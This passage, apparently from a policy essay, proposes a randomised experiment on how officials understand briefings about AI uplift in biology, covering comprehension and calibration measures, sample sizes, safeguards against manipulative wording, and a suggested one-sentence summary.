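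Nobody appears to have tested whether officials understand uplift better when they see the level, the trend or both. Researchers could randomly assign officials to read one of three briefings. The first would give only the Active Site result, the second would give only the rise in test scores, and the third would give both and explain that nobody has published a trial of the newer models. Researchers could add neutral background text to make all three the same length.

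The participants should be civil servants and legislative staff who advise on security, health or technology. They may be hard to recruit. In one of the 12 studies that tested a mental models message, only 7–12% of the small companies in the target audience returned a postal questionnaire. Recruiting through training colleges, as Friedman and colleagues did at the National War College, would probably work better.

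To measure comprehension, researchers could show participants ten statements and ask whether the briefing supports each one, contradicts it or leaves it open. All three versions leave open the statement "Today's models do not help novices", so anyone who marks it as supported has read too much into the evidence.

Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. To test it, participants could give ranges that they are 80% sure contain the true values of ten figures the briefings leave out, such as the share of people with AI who succeeded at cell culture. For a well-calibrated reader, about eight of the ten ranges would contain the true value. Participants could also forecast the result of the next trial, but one result cannot show calibration, because most participants might be right or wrong together.

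Finally, participants would choose between making no change, paying for more trials, drafting rules for later use and bringing rules into force now. Their choices would show whether the form of the evidence affects policy, although none of the options is the correct answer.

The sample size depends on the smallest difference worth finding. These figures give an 80% chance of detecting it, with a stricter threshold for significance (1.7% instead of 5%) because there are three pairs of groups to compare:

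| Difference between two groups | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 70% choose a policy | 121 | 363 |
| 50% and 65% choose a policy | 223 | 669 |
| 50% and 60% choose a policy | 513 | 1,539 |
| 0.3 standard deviations in comprehension | 233 | 699 |

About 720 officials would be enough to detect a 15-point difference in policy choice and a modest difference in comprehension. With 200, the researchers could reliably detect only differences in policy choice of about 26 points or more. They could test the questions on members of the public first.

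### Is careful wording manipulation?

Testing wording on officials could teach an adviser how to steer them. The experiment would show which briefing produces the most support for new rules, and an adviser who wanted those rules could use that one. Issues in Science and Technology says risk communication should "inform decisions, not manipulate them", but that intention does not prevent an adviser from misusing the results.

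A stronger safeguard is to commit in advance to choosing the briefing only on readers' comprehension and calibration. Researchers would still publish the policy choices readers made after each version, so that everyone could see its effect. Advisers could also ask someone who opposes their recommendation to check the briefing for missing facts. Untested wording also influences readers, in a direction nobody knows, so avoiding tests would not make a briefing neutral.

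Even so, whoever writes the comprehension questions decides what counts as understanding. If every question is about danger, readers could get a perfect score after reading a briefing that leaves out the drawbacks of safeguards. Scientists who use AI models in their research should therefore help draw the influence diagram and write the questions.

### If the minister remembers one sentence

A busy minister may forget nearly all of a 200-word briefing, but a one-sentence summary can be accurate and still leave the main question open. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* summarises Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis as finding that AI models often gave participants wrong advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. A reader could conclude either that AI is too unreliable to be dangerous or that it will become dangerous once developers fix the mistakes.

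The adviser should therefore write the sentence to be remembered instead of leaving the choice to chance:

AI did not measurably help untrained people in a 2025 laboratory trial, but nobody has published a trial of today's better models.

Two weeks after the experiment, the researchers could ask participants to write down the one thing they remember from the briefing. If many recall only the first half of this sentence, the writer could try swapping its halves. Ministers' staff can put the expiry date and the expected date of the next trial in the calendar, so nobody has to remember to look again.
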